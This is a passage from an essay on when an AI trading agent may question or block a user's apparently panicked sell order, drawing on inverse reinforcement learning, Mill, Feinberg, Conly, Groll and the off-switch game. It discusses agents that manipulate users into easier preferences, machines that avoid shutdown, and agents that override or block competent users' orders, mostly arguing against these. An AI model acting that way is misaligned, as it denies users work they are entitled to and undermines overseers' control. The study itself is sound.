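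Chan and colleagues chose simulations partly because they knew the simulated person's reward function. With real people, they would have had to infer it first, and a mistaken theory of bias could have corrupted both the inference and the test.

### What stays hidden when the bias is known

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may be unable to work out what that person would do without the bias. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate non-exponential discounting with a gym example. Buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, with each coming one step after the last. Going home is worth 0. A reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value.

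From home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys a membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a naive person goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership, while a "resolute" one sticks to the plan and exercises.

Now compare the naive person with an invented one who discounts in the same way but simply likes having a membership.

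| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as judged at home | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan if later rewards counted in full | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Both people assign the same value to each choice, so they behave identically and slip equally often. An AI could know their discounting formula and watch them forever without learning which of them to push towards the treadmill.

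Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where each episode ends, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in a biased person but would call for different behaviour without the bias. The theorem covers naive, sophisticated and resolute people, and requires only that biased and unbiased discounting give the next step different weights. This is a serious obstacle for an agent meant to infer what a user really wants by observing their trades and correcting for present bias.

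The theorem doesn't contradict Evans and colleagues, because their program considered only a narrow range of preferences. It assumed that walkers cared about where they ate, not about the pleasure of setting off for a café. The AI could similarly assume that nobody enjoys gym memberships for their own sake. It could also seek other evidence, such as whether the person would join a gym that was about to close. Only the person who likes memberships would join.

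### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that the person chooses in the same way throughout. But a new investor may sell the first two times prices fall, regret it, and hold the third time. Counting every choice equally would make the early sales look like part of a lasting preference.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically, with no simulations or human subjects. They first consider a person whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this person by copying their latest choice, but can't in general learn anything more about their preferences. Someone who always watches thrillers may dislike every other kind of film, or may like every kind equally. An agent deciding whether to question a sale needs to know how strongly the user prefers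 one outcome to another, so learning only the favourite isn't enough.

The observer can learn more if the person is noisily rational and gradually finds out what they like. How often the person chooses a less preferred option then shows how much they value it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's estimates improve with time. In one of their examples, the average error roughly halves when the number of observed choices quadruples. They only conjecture some other guarantees for this kind of learner.

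These guarantees are of limited use for the sell order. Large market falls are rare, so an investor may not live through enough of them for the averages to converge. The theorems also assume that the person's choices eventually reflect what they want, apart from random noise, and this assumption fails for someone who panics in every fall for thirty years.

### Using the note as evidence

The agent can learn more from the user's note than from another sale. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to be a rational seller or a panicking saver. Both would sell tonight, so a sale doesn't change the odds. But if one in five panicking savers would write "Don't let me sell in a panic", compared with one in fifty rational sellers, the note raises the probability that the user is panicking from 50% to 91%.

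These numbers are invented, but they show why the second version of the case gives the agent more evidence. Like Beth taking the long route, a user who writes the note seems to expect a temptation and want to avoid it. The calculation is still only as reliable as its list of explanations, which leaves out a user who meant what the note said in spring but has since found a house.

AI agents built on language models face the same problem, even if they never carry out this calculation. When Dawn, the program that interpreted people's screenshots, inferred that one man's cooking was bad for his research, it had to assume something about which activity he valued more. A language model probably picks up such assumptions from its training text. Many of them should be sensible, because people wrote the text and rely on similar assumptions about each other. But users can't easily inspect the model's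 assumptions, whereas anyone can read the list of errors that Evans and colleagues gave their program. For example, a model trained on thousands of warnings about panic selling may be too quick to attribute a sale to panic.

Better inference would give an agent a stronger incentive to take over a person's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an agent knows what an imperfectly rational person wants and cares only about getting it for them, it will always do better by replacing the person's decisions with perfect ones. If the agent is unsure what the person wants, it may even gain by manipulating them into wanting something easier to provide, because the new preference might count as theirs.

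Armstrong and Mindermann try to define overriding a user's preferences as putting the user in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. But the definition has no natural baseline, so an agent that merely fails to make the user perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. An agent that relied on it would treat a panic sale only as a loss to prevent and give no weight to the user's decision to sell.

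## When a mistaken choice may be interfered with

Suppose the agent knows that the order to sell is a mistake. The user has a secure job, won't need the £16,000 for 25 years, would not sell if calm, and will regret selling. Whether the agent may stop the sale depends on why people should leave one another alone.

### Two reasons to leave people alone

In *On Liberty*, Mill gives two reasons not to interfere with a person's choices. First, people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so an outsider who interferes will probably get it wrong. Second, choosing for oneself has value, because people develop judgement, foresight and self-control only by using them. Here Mill draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt's ideal of "the highest and most harmonious development" of a person's powers. The second reason can still apply when an outsider does know better.

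If the agent does know better, the argument from knowledge no longer counts against interfering. The argument from development still does, because an investor whose agent blocks every panic sale may never learn to hold on when prices fall. This argument is weaker when the agent blocks only one sale, since the user loses little practice, and when the mistake would lose the user most of their savings, since they would then have fewer choices left to practise on. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, also doubts that people learn as well from freedom as Mill hoped. She argues that they often carry on with whatever is making them worse off. Following Aristotle, she thinks making good decisions under guidance helps people make good decisions later.

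Both of Mill's reasons leave bystanders free to advise, argue and plead, and he calls it "a great misunderstanding" to read him as asking for indifference. He wants people to have "perfect freedom, legal and social, to do the action and stand the consequences". Because he includes social freedom, the principle covers private companies and the agents they run as well as the state.

### The unsafe bridge

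The standard example of permissible interference comes from Mill's *On Liberty*, and the permission is narrow. A passer-by may seize someone about to step onto a bridge if the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them. Mill argues that this doesn't really infringe the person's liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and they don't want to fall into the river.

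If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks others should warn the person and then let them cross, because only that person can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly.

Selling after prices fall is like crossing a risky bridge, because nobody knows what prices will do next. Under Mill's rule, the agent should therefore warn the user and then sell. But a frightened user may be in the state of excitement that Mill's exception describes, so the agent needs to know how much fear is enough for the exception to apply.

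### Whether a bias makes a choice involuntary

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exception into a general test in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his view, others may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice isn't voluntary enough. A choice is fully voluntary if a competent person makes it knowing the relevant facts, free from coercion and manipulation, and not in distorting circumstances such as exhaustion, agitation or severe time pressure. Hardly any choice meets this standard, and Feinberg doesn't require it. He requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is graver, more likely or harder to undo.

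A choice can be voluntary and still be foolish. In one of Feinberg's examples, a patient asks a doctor for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about what he is asking for, and the doctor has grounds to refuse. If he accepts that it will harm him and says the pleasure is worth it, his choice is voluntary, though it may be unwise.

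By this test, an order to sell that a tired, frightened user gives at 11 pm is less than fully voluntary. But a sale is fairly easy to undo. If the fund rises by 2% before the user changes their mind, buying back the same shares costs an extra £320, plus any fees and tax. If the agent holds against the user's wishes and the fund falls by 2%, the user loses £320. The stakes on a single night therefore don't require an unusually high standard of voluntariness.

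Cognitive biases create a larger problem for Feinberg. Nearly every choice is biased to some degree, so if any bias made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit interference almost everywhere, and hard paternalists would have little left to argue for. Conly thinks this shows that there is no natural line between voluntary and involuntary choices. She points out that Feinberg's test already counts many acts as involuntary that people do willingly but without thinking very clearly. Informed choice has no clear boundary either. A motorcyclist may know that riding without a helmet is dangerous but never have pictured life with a brain injury. Conly describes such people as "sort of" knowing the facts, and thinks most of us live like that most of the time. She would stop looking for a line and ask only whether interference does more good than harm.

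She is right that the boundary is blurred, but some biases threaten voluntariness much more than others. Like the person on Mill's bridge, a user who misreads £16,000 as £1,600 and sells to save what is left doesn't know what they are doing. Loss aversion and present bias, by contrast, usually change how much weight people give to outcomes they understand. The frightened user knows that selling means swapping shares for cash, so an agent that calls the order involuntary has to rely on its own view of how much a calm evening should count against a pension.

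The bias also has to change the choice. Some people who gambled in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem would probably have done so under either wording, and it would be odd to call their choices involuntary just because the wording they saw favored gambling.

Even when a choice isn't voluntary enough, Feinberg's test permits very little interference. The passer-by may hold the person at the bridge until they know about the danger, but may not decide where they should walk instead. Similarly, the agent may hold the sale until the user has reread the balance, and must then do as they ask. This limit works less well when the user is afraid, because the fear may last as long as the market keeps falling. An agent that waited for the user to calm down could refuse for weeks, treating each new order as further evidence of panic. A pause based on the user's state of mind therefore needs a fixed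 end that the agent can't extend.

### The case for interfering

Economists have long accepted that governments may step in when one person's choices harm others, as with pollution. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, argues that people's mistakes about their own interests can justify intervention too. He calls these mistakes behavioural market failures, and they include present bias, inattention to costs that aren't prominent, unrealistic optimism and misjudged probabilities. Competition sometimes protects people, but companies that exploit these mistakes can also outcompete those that don't.

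Sunstein's most striking example is a finding by Gruber and Mullainathan that cigarette taxes appear to make smokers happier. If people's choices always served their own welfare, raising the price of something they want to buy should make them worse off. The finding suggests that at least some smokers benefit when someone makes it harder for them to do what they choose. He accepts that smoking is unusual because it is addictive.

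Sunstein wants to correct people's means and leave their ends alone. He thinks information, warnings and default rules are usually the best responses, because people differ and governments make mistakes. He calls these methods "soft" because they leave every option open, though Feinberg uses the word in a different sense. But Sunstein doesn't rule out mandates and bans where the benefits clearly exceed the costs.

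Conly defends coercion more directly. She imagines a man about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She tells him what it is and he refuses to believe her, so she grabs his arm. She says that letting him drink out of respect for his decision would be "gratuitous cruelty". This goes further than Mill's bridge example, because the man has heard the warning and rejected it. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are similar. Most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, and years of public education haven't stopped people from starting, so she would ban cigarettes. She thinks nudges offer "the worst of both worlds", since they manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin their lives.

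She answers the charge of disrespect by arguing that people who care about someone should want that person to reach their own goals. She writes that "it is not disrespectful to accurately estimate someone's abilities" and to respond accordingly. She would help people pursue only what they value, so she opposes arranged marriages and bans on unpromising careers. She also opposes them because nobody knows enough to predict which marriages or careers will succeed; twelve publishers, for example, rejected J. K. Rowling.

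Parts of Conly's argument don't carry over easily to a trading agent. She wants elected governments to pass laws, and explicitly doesn't want individuals to interfere in each other's lives. Voters can debate and repeal a law, and it applies to everyone. Her argument therefore supports a public rule that holds all large sales overnight after a sharp fall in prices better than it supports one company's agent deciding that one user is panicking.

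Her cost–benefit test can also permit a good deal of interference with people who were right. The invented detector in "Deciding whether a choice is biased" flagged 170 orders, of which 80 were mistakes and 90 were sound. Suppose that blocking a mistaken sale saves the user £500 on average, and blocking a sound one costs the user £400:

- Users who were making a mistake gain 80 × £500 = £40,000.
- Users who were not lose 90 × £400 = £36,000.
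- Blocking all 170 sales produces a net gain of £4,000.

Blocking passes the test even though most of the people it stops knew what they were doing. Conly and Sunstein would also count how people feel about losing control. If each of the 170 users dislikes it as much as losing £30, the cost rises by £5,100 and the net gain becomes a loss of £1,100. Sunstein calls counting these feelings the thin version of the argument from autonomy, in which freedom to choose matters as part of people's welfare. In the thick version, freedom to choose matters in itself, and a large enough benefit doesn't automatically outweigh it.

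### Why being right may not be enough

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, defends a thick version with the example of Fatima, who loves loud concerts and refuses to wear earplugs. Her doctors have warned that she may lose her hearing within a year. On the night of a concert, her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't go. Groll thinks Rob has wronged her because the decision was hers, even if he is right about her hearing and she later thanks him.

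One explanation is that Rob has insulted her. Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll quotes, holds that someone acts paternalistically when they aim to affect a matter that is legitimately another person's to control, and substitute their own judgement or action because they think it is better. She thinks this delivers "a special sort of insult" to competent people. Her definition doesn't require the interferer to act for the other person's good, so it could cover a broker's agent that overrules a user to keep the user's money invested.

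A true remark can still be an insult. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell points out that a stranger who tells someone in the street that they are overweight can't defend the remark just by showing that it is true. Similarly, an agent with excellent evidence that a user is panicking may still insult them by acting on it. Cornell thinks that even giving people information can be insulting, as it would be to read out the calorie counts to everyone in the queue at McDonald's.

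An insult alone, though, seems too small to explain the wrong. Someone might reasonably put up with one to avoid losing their home. Fox (2019) criticises the idea that paternalism insults rational people in a unique and especially serious way. David Enoch asks what could be objectionable about believing that someone is likely to choose badly if the evidence supports it. Groll once thought that an insulting motive was part of the explanation, but criticisms by Enoch and the philosopher Peter de Marneffe have more or less persuaded him otherwise.

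Groll's alternative is about authority. In an earlier article, *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), he argues that doing what someone wants, because they want it, can still fail to respect their will. Suppose the agent scores the user's options for their effect on the user's welfare, giving holding 55 points and selling 50. It then adds 10 points to selling because the user has asked for it and would hate a refusal. Selling now leads 60 to 55, so the agent sells, but it would have refused if holding had scored 61. It has treated the order as one more fact about what would be good for the user. Groll thinks a competent person's decision about their own good should settle what others do for that person's sake, rather than just being weighed with other considerations.

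In his later paper, Groll describes this as a right that competent people have to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good, unless they authorise somebody else. In a second version of Fatima's story, she needs to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. He doesn't have to lend it, but Groll thinks he still wrongs her if his reason is that he knows better than she does what is good for her. An AI that refuses to place the order, while leaving the user free to sell by hand, is in a similar position. On Groll's view, the refusal isn't justified just because the user had no right to the AI's help.

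Groll argues that surprise parties and bringing a partner soup usually don't violate the right, because people have implicitly permitted such things. Partners give each other broad permission to look after one another, and students let a professor set requirements for their own good, such as handing in a draft. A user who opens a trading account has authorised the agent to trade for them, but unless the terms say more, it is hard to see how they have also authorised it to refuse a trade because the user seems upset. Groll doesn't claim that the right is absolute, so a serious enough harm could still outweigh it.

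### The welfarist's reply

Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, can reply that respect for autonomy is a useful rule rather than a basic value. Sunstein compares it with the rule against lying. Most people feel uneasy when they lie, and the rule usually works well, but on reflection they agree that a parent should lie to a kidnapper to save a child. Respecting people's decisions usually makes their lives go better too. Perhaps that is the only reason to do it, and if so, it makes more sense to look directly at their welfare. Sunstein offers this argument tentatively and calls it possibly "reckless". A defender of autonomy could also reverse it and say that welfare is the crude rule of thumb.

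He also has a less speculative reply. People don't choose for themselves how to clean their tap water or what safety equipment to put on a train, and if they had to make all such decisions, they would have no time left for the ones they care about. Having others make some decisions can therefore give people more control over their lives. This is a good reason to let an agent handle decisions that a user hasn't thought about, but a much weaker reason to reverse one the user has just made.

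The anti-freeze example is the best evidence that authority over one's own life has limits. But it is an easy case, because the man is wrong about a plain fact, the harm is nearly certain and can't be undone, and he would put the glass down if he believed the warning. A financial equivalent would be a user who tells the agent to transfer £16,000 to a fraudster posing as their bank and won't believe it is a fraud. The agent would have a strong reason to hold the payment, because the user doesn't want to give money to a thief. The frightened seller, by contrast, wants what the order will bring about. Blocking the sale is justified only if a somewhat larger pension is reason enough to take the decision from someone who understands it, and a welfarist who accepts that will have trouble saying which ordinary decisions remain the user's own.

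Cornell's position between the two sides seems right for milder corrections. People make mistakes, and someone who treats every challenge to their judgement as an affront lacks humility. Occasional intervention by someone who generally respects a person needn't imply that the person can't run their own life, but constant interference does. On this view, a user has little reason to resent an agent that asks one blunt question after a 20% fall, but good reason to resent one that questions every trade.

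### "You would have agreed"

In the first version of the case, the user has left no instruction, but the agent might still appeal to consent by arguing that the user would have agreed to the delay if asked in spring. However, the user never did agree, and Cornell doubts that interference is permissible just because people would or should consent to it.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), Enoch explains why appeals to hypothetical consent sometimes matter and sometimes don't. He distinguishes two things people value in autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living in a way that fits one's deep commitments. Only actual consent can satisfy a concern with sovereignty, but hypothetical consent can matter to non-alienation because what a person would agree to may reflect what they care about most.

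When an unconscious patient needs surgery, doctors can't ask what the patient wants, so they do well to follow the patient's known commitments, such as a religious objection to blood transfusions. The user at 11 pm is awake and has just told the agent to sell. If they have spent years saving to retire near their daughter, holding may fit their life better than selling, and they may feel less alienated from the result. But an agent that holds has still overruled them, and what they would have said in spring can't give it the authority they are refusing it tonight.

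Even if the agent can predict that someone would agree, it may not learn what they are committed to. Perhaps the user would have agreed in spring because they were tired of answering questions, or because the agent argued persuasively. On Enoch's account, the agent would have to show that the agreement would have come from something the user cares about deeply, which is close to the informed preference that has been hard to infer.

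### Standing instructions

A person who tells the agent "Don't let me sell in a panic" has actually consented to being stopped. The classic example of such a standing instruction comes from Homer. Odysseus, or Ulysses in Latin, wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Such arrangements are therefore called Ulysses contracts. In psychiatry, for example, some people with bipolar disorder ask in advance for treatment during a future episode, even if they refuse it at the time.

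Such instructions are puzzling because a person's latest decision normally overrides earlier ones. A patient who agreed to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday. But committing oneself in advance can be a way of running one's own life, and if the rule had no exceptions, nobody could get others to help them resist their own impulses. The people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who chose to limit their phone use would have lost a tool that most of them wanted.

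Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future use of it. He was also reluctant to hold people to personal commitments forever, except for contracts about money. That exception doesn't obviously cover the user's note. People need to rely on financial contracts, but nobody else has relied on the user's promise to stay calm, and only the user stands to lose if they break it.

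Odysseus's order is also much clearer than the note. He says exactly what the crew should do when he changes his mind, and they know when the ship reaches the Sirens and when it has passed them. The note doesn't define panic, set a time limit or cover what happens if the user cancels it. Obeying it could also cost someone a house deposit, whereas being tied up for an hour does Odysseus little harm.

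In the psychiatric version, doctors usually have grounds to override the later refusal because the illness has taken away the patient's capacity to decide. In the case of the note, fear of losing money rarely does that. The agent therefore has two instructions from the same competent person and must work out which one that person has given priority.

### Cancelling the note at 11 pm

A good deal depends on what the user actually writes. Repeating an order is different from cancelling the instruction that restricts it.

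| Message at 11 pm | What it does to the note | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell everything." | Leaves it in force, because this is the request the user foresaw | Show the note and ask whether this is the panic it meant |
| "I remember the note. I've lost my job and need the cash." | Gives a reason that probably puts the sale outside the note | Sell |
| "Ignore the note and sell." | Cancels it, though a panicking user might write exactly this | Confirm once that the user means to cancel, then sell |

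The last row is the most open to dispute. When an instruction doesn't mention cancellation, it seems safer to apply the ordinary rule that the user's latest instruction counts, since the alternative lets the agent decide how far the user has bound themselves. One objection is that the agent should wait until morning, because the user wrote the note to stop themselves from giving in at such a moment, and an agent that sells after one more message makes it nearly useless. This would be convincing if the user had said that the note should survive a change of mind, but they asked for help against panic without giving up the power to withdraw the request.

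A weak obstacle may also work better than expected. The phone limits reduced use even though most people could postpone a block. A reminder may not help a frightened investor as much, because closing an app is easier than watching savings fall.

Users who want more protection can ask for it in advance. They could write in the note, "If I cancel this, wait until noon the next day, then do what I say." If the user then demanded the sale at 11:05 pm, the agent would have clear authority to wait, because the user had already decided how it should treat such demands. The clause would need an exception for emergencies, and it should expire after a year or so, because people's plans can change and they may forget to update an old note.

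The best time to settle this was when the user wrote the note. The agent could have asked what would count as panic, whether the user could cancel the note, and how quickly a cancellation should take effect. If it accepted a vague instruction without asking, it shouldn't use the vagueness to justify following its own judgement during a market fall.

Sometimes a delay before the trade removes the conflict. Many index funds process orders only once a day, so an order placed at 11 pm may not go through until the next day. The agent can place the order, tell the user the deadline for withdrawing it, and show them the note again in the morning. The user has a night to think, and the sale goes ahead unless they stop it.

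## When the AI should defer to the person

In practice, an agent can only estimate whether an order to sell is a mistake, and the user has their own view of the order. Even if interference were permissible, the agent would need a reason to think its judgement was better than the user's. It would also have to weigh the harm of interfering with a sound order against the harm of carrying out a mistaken one.

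### An uncertain machine and a rational person

The best-known argument for deference is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a machine that serves a person would let that person switch it off. In the paper's model, the machine has a plan but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the person. It can carry out the plan, drop it, or announce it and let the person decide. A rational person lets the plan go ahead only if it would benefit them.

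Suppose the trading agent plans to cancel the sale. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the order is a mistake, in which case cancelling saves the user £1,000. There is a 10% chance that the user really needs the cash, in which case cancelling costs them £4,000. Compared with selling as ordered:

- Cancelling without asking is worth 0.9 × £1,000 − 0.1 × £4,000 = £500 on average.
- Proposing to cancel, and leaving the decision to a rational user, is worth 0.9 × £1,000 = £900. The user accepts if the sale is a mistake and refuses if they need the money.

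Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether its plan will turn out well or badly. The person's decision gives the machine information it lacks.

Deferring can be the better choice even if the user isn't perfectly rational. If they make the right decision with probability *c* in either case, deferring is worth 900*c* − 400(1 − *c*), which is more than £500 when *c* is above about 69%. An agent that is 90% sure of itself should therefore defer to a user who is right only 70% of the time, because that user will probably catch the rare case in which cancelling is very expensive.

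If the machine is certain, it has nothing to learn from the person, and deferring only adds the risk that they will choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to an imperfect person. But a machine that is wrongly certain would follow the same reasoning.

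Between these extremes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for how much better deferring is than the next best option. If the machine's estimate of the plan's value has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and follows a normal distribution, then

advantage of deferring = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*ₒ

Here *r* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value to them rises, and *c*ₒ is the probability that they overrule the machine's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions reflect what is good for them.

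The formula gives weaker support for deferring to a user who may be panicking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, whereas a frightened investor may choose worst when the stakes are highest. If the user would sell regardless of the merits, *r* is zero and the agent learns nothing from their insistence. But the agent would need good evidence that the user would do so, and selling after a fall isn't enough.

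The person may also lack facts that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. More communication never lowers the best result the person and machine can expect, so an agent that knows about an exit fee should mention it before leaving the decision to the user. But adding limited communication can make the best policy less deferential.

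### A machine that departs from orders

In the off-switch game, a machine that defers lets the person make the final decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that makes the final decision itself. The person gives a series of orders, and the machine treats each one as evidence of what they value. It then takes whichever action looks best on its current estimate of those values, even if the person ordered something else.

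A machine that has the right model of the person and makes the best use of the evidence does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes errs. All of the gain comes from disobeying, because both machines get the same result when they follow the same order. The worse the person chooses, the more the machine can eventually gain, but the gain takes longer because the person's orders are also poorer evidence of what the person wants.

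Milli and colleagues then simulated machines with the wrong model. A machine whose model included irrelevant features of the choices obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A machine whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed.

An agent that manages savings could easily make the second error. Suppose its model includes growth and fees but not upcoming expenses, and the agent assumes that people want high growth and low fees. Selling investments sacrifices expected growth and may incur a fee, so nothing in the model explains why a sensible person would sell. The agent would classify every sale for a house deposit as a mistake, and more computing power wouldn't correct this.

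Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period as a safeguard, in which the machine obeys every order and checks whether its model, given that order alone, would have recommended the same action. With the estimation method they favour, the two should almost always match. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something and the machine should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

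A trading agent could pass this test and still have the wrong model. The model might fit ten monthly deposits perfectly, because the feature it lacks matters only when the user needs cash. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for an agent that has observed its user during at most one market fall.

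### Whether to sell, ask or block

An agent can usually ask the user about a sale instead of carrying it out or blocking it. Asking takes the user's time and may put off someone who has a good reason to sell. To compare the three options, let *p* be the probability that the order is a mistake. As before, carrying out a mistaken sale costs £1,000 and blocking a sale the user needs costs £4,000. Suppose also that asking costs £20 in time and annoyance, catches half the mistakes, and wrongly stops 5% of the sales that users need.

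| The agent | Loss if the order is a mistake | Loss if the need is real | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells | £1,000 | £0 | 1,000*p* |
| Asks, then follows the answer | £20 + £500 | £20 + £200 | 300*p* + 220 |
| Blocks the sale | £0 | £4,000 | 4,000(1 − *p*) |

Selling is cheapest when *p* is below about 31%, asking is cheapest between about 31% and 88%, and blocking is cheapest only above about 88%. For orders flagged by the invented detector in "Deciding whether a choice is biased", *p* was 47%. At that level, selling costs £470 on average, asking £361 and blocking £2,120, so the agent should ask.

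The thresholds depend a lot on how good the question is. If it caught only 10% of mistakes instead of half, asking would be best only when *p* was between about 0.73 and 0.80. If it never put off anyone with a real need, asking would be worthwhile once *p* passed 0.04. The £20 matters much less than the chance of putting someone off a sale they need, so a designer should work harder on wording the question neutrally than on making it quick.

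Blocking also requires the agent to know how reliable its own estimates are. When *p* is 90%, blocking costs £400 and asking costs £490, so blocking saves £90. But if the agent is overconfident, and only 80% of the orders it rates at 90% are mistakes, blocking costs £800 and asking costs £460, so blocking costs the user £340 more than asking.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is any wrong the agent does by overriding a competent person. If this wrong adds a cost of *w* to blocking, the expected loss from blocking becomes 4,000(1 − *p*) + *w*. Asking costs only £520 even when a mistake is certain, so blocking is never best if *w* is greater than £520. Someone who accepts Groll's view of authority would object to putting a price on the wrong at all.

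The calculation also treats each order separately. A user who gets the same question every month may stop reading it, so the question catches a smaller share of mistakes. A user whose agent blocks a sale may move their money to a broker with no safeguards. The £1,000 figure depends on an assumption about what the user would want without the bias.

### How well language models judge

Many agents get their estimate of *p* from a language model, and these models have biases of their own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, and Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same 13 moral dilemmas as 285 Americans. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly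 than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. The models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit.

A model biased toward answering "no" might say no both to "Should I sell?" and to "Should I keep the fund?" If it is also biased toward inaction, it would recommend staying invested, as a wise adviser might after a market fall. A designer who watches the model talk a frightened user out of selling can't tell from that conversation whether it judged well or simply prefers inaction.

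Chatbot training may cause both biases. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without that training. This evidence comes from only one family of models, and Dolan notes that the team didn't test whether the biased advice changed what people did.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". This makes it hard to say what moral views a model has, and it is also a reason not to let the model overrule anyone.

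The wording of a choice still affects newer models' answers. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 high-stakes decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the same odds both as a chance of success and as a chance of failure. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Changing the description changed the answer in 32% of cases overall, with rates of 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the wording stressed success to "no" when it stressed failure.

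If a trading agent's judgment changes from "uncertain" to "no", it could block a trade instead of asking the user about it. Sher and McKenzie's objection to framing experiments applies here too, since a user who talks about the chance of failure may be revealing a worry that the agent should take into account. But rewriting every probability in one standard form partly fixes the problem. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced changes in the advice from 34% to 7%.

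Letting a model reason for longer may not make it less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce any model's bias. As with people, an irrelevant number pulled all seven models' estimates towards it, by about 16% of the answer scale on average. A fund's old price of £20,000 could be such a number.

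Framing affected the models in the opposite direction from people. All seven also leaned the opposite way from people on loss aversion, but each bias had only five test questions, so that result could be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that training may have led the models to weigh gains and losses equally. If so, an agent may be too quick to treat a user's dislike of losses as an error.

Telling a model to avoid bias can make it less accurate. *CogBias* (2026) reports that such instructions improved three models' average accuracy on framing from 18% to 24%, but lowered it on the two biases closest to the sell order. Accuracy fell from 82% to 63% on the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winners and keep losers, and from 43% to 22% on present bias.

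Removing a model's biases wouldn't guarantee good judgement, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. An agent that always advised holding an investment would be immune to framing, but it wouldn't help someone who needed to sell to pay a deposit.

People are biased too, so the agent's biases need to be compared with theirs. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in which models' biases were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors. None of these experiments compares an agent with a frightened investor deciding about their own savings. The agent might well be better at calculating fees and tax, but the user is much more likely to know about the deposit. These results give no general reason to trust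 the agent's judgement over the user's, and they give some reason to doubt that a reported 90% probability is accurate.

### Predicting what patients would want

The care of patients who can't make decisions allows a more direct comparison between software and people. Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed how patients would answer questions about hypothetical treatments. The guesses were right 68% of the time. The following year, the same team reported that a simple rule did about as well. The rule was to predict that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Other researchers have since proposed software that would predict a patient's wishes from personal data.

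Such software could be useful for an unconscious patient, because it would replace or supplement one guess about the patient's wishes with another, but the user at 11 pm can answer directly. As with Ellis and Huang's scores, accuracy here means only matching the person's own answer.

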